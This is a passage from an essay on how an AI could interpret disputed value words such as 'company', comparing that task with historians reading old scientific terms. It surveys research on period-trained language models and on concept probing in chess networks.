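It also matters which part of a network the auditor examines. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the program, although it had never seen a human game. But in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that such concepts fade as the calculation proceeds in another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts like control of the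 centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. An auditor who found the human category in an early layer might wrongly conclude that the network bases its decisions on it.

As a rule for choosing between translations, counting both costs is still only a proposal.

### Acting only where the readings agree

Field counts a sentence about mass as true only if it is true on every admissible reading, and an AI could choose its actions in the same way. If it can't tell whether "company" has to be aware of us, it can arrange for a neighbour to visit the widow, which is company on either reading. A preference for the short reading then does no harm, as long as the AI still treats the longer one as admissible.

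Historians can be this cautious because they can report what Newton got right on both readings and leave the rest open. An AI may have to choose between options that are all bad on some reading. Suppose a town has 1,000 lonely people and enough volunteers to visit 100 of them. A program could talk to the other 900. On the short reading this gives them company, but on the longer one it gives them none and may discourage them from looking for any. If the AI acts only where the readings agree, it leaves 900 people without company on either reading.

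The number of available plans also falls quickly as the number of readings grows, for example if each reading rules out a fifth of the plans independently of the others.

| Number of readings | Plans acceptable on all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |

Different readings of one word usually rule out many of the same plans, so the real figures would be less severe. But an AI has to interpret many words at once, and two readings each of "company", "freedom", "health", "consent" and "fairness" make ten readings in total.

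An AI could regain some freedom to act by weighting the readings by their probability, as de Blanc's agent does. But this brings back the original problem, because a reading that starts at a billion to one against has practically no influence. Dropping improbable readings from the list has the same effect. Readings must therefore be admitted on some basis other than length, perhaps that a fair number of speakers defend them. Some people will then defend very strict readings, such as that only relatives are company, and each one admitted further restricts what the AI may do.

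A simpler option in the lonely town is for the AI to describe the program plainly to the 900 people, without calling it company, and ask who would like to use it. This works when each person can decide for themselves, but not when one decision binds everybody, such as whether the town should stop paying for visits.

Researchers sometimes keep several answers open when they grade language models. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, wrote 866 questions to test whether models can answer as English-language writers of 1831 to 1930 would have. For 80 of the questions, they collected more than one authentic answer and used the differences between them to judge how far a model's answer could acceptably stray. Keeping several answers open is easier in grading, because an examiner can accept them all and never has to act on any of them.

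### Interpreters who lack the new theory

A chemist who had never heard of oxygen would not be tempted to find it in Priestley's writings, but historians can't forget what they know. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth give the example of someone studying the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot forget the war that followed. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), the historian Quentin Skinner warned that we always bring expectations about what a writer must have been saying, and may "discover" a view in an old text because of a chance similarity of terms.

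Language models have the same trouble. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and told it to continue in the same style. A second model, which they trained to estimate when a text was written, dated the continuations mostly to the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help.

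Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected text, worked better. A fine-tuned model's continuations fooled the automatic judge. The researchers then showed experts four answers to the same question, one of them from a real period source. The experts picked the real one 56 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent of the time.

Three experts had also tried to judge answers one at a time, and found it hard. They often had to look up facts few people remember, such as that doctors around 1914 often blamed beriberi on a fungus. They also had to decide how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 would plausibly have been, and they agreed only moderately. This is a problem for the whole approach, because people who can't reliably recognise a period view are poorly placed to certify that a machine's answers reflect one.

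Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that researchers may need to train models on old text from the start. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) supports this, reporting that such models keep historical periods apart better than fine-tuned ones. Several larger models appeared in 2026, mostly for English. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one for Classical Chinese.

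It is difficult to keep later knowledge out of models trained on historical texts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report that their 13-billion-parameter model has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its training data was meant to stop at the end of 1930. They also used a present-day model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade its answers while training it to hold conversations, and they admit that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically.

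Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter. They trained their model, TypewriterLM, to converse using answers whose words came almost entirely from the period documents they were based on. The model showed knowledge of at most 0.6 per cent of the later events they asked about, but of only about 20 per cent of the events before 1913, so general ignorance probably explains part of the low figure for later events. They traced one leak, about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a series of volumes that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. Later social values could also have leaked in, and Luo and colleagues note that these are much harder to detect than dates.

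Even a model with no leaks may not represent any particular time. The historian Benjamin Breen asked talkie a hundred times what year it was, and reports in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that the median answer was around 1860. In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, Thierry Poibeau argues that such models capture the texts that happen to survive and do not simulate past minds or populations. This is a serious objection to using them to infer what people in the past believed. It matters less for studying how chemists used a word in print, because historians rely on surviving print for that anyway, but it matters again for studying what Priestley himself intended.

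These models could still help with some of the disputed words. TypewriterLM's cut-off is 1913, the year of Bohr's atomic model. Researchers could use the language of that year to describe a particle with the right charge and mass but no definite orbit, and see how readily TypewriterLM applies the word "electron" to it. The result would bear on Putnam's claim that speakers like Bohr would have accepted a corrected description, although someone who knows quantum mechanics would have to write the description and could steer the answer. This is only a proposal so far. The closest existing work is a small trial by Luo and colleagues, who gave the model words whose meanings changed with industrialisation and found that it could produce both older and newer senses. Priestley is harder to study this way because most of the models' training text dates from after 1800.

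There is also some evidence that ignorance of later events is not the best qualification for an interpreter. On the period-writing tasks in *Chronologic*, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and talkie 32.9, on a scale where authentic answers average 90. Talkie's original version did rank first in a separate comparison of how much probability open models gave to the authentic answers. The modern models tended to caricature the period, with too many thees and thous and exaggeratedly pious women. But when the researchers showed the modern reasoning models one of their own poor answers next to an authentic one, the models picked the authentic one 71 to 84 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that encouraging a model to reflect on its own anachronisms may work better than keeping it ignorant of later events.

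An interpreter could easily be told to criticise its own translations in the same spirit. However, the models in that test were given an authentic answer to compare with their own, whereas the authentic answer for "dephlogisticated air" or "company" is itself in dispute.

Interpreters who lack an AI's theory of human values are easy to find, since most people and older AI systems lack it. Several modern AI systems would be a poor substitute. Levine and colleagues point out that today's models are all closely related, because their makers trained them directly or indirectly on the web. If ten of them agreed about "company", the agreement could come from a shared bias. But an interpreter with an older picture of the world may misunderstand what a plan would do, and it will prefer its own categories too.
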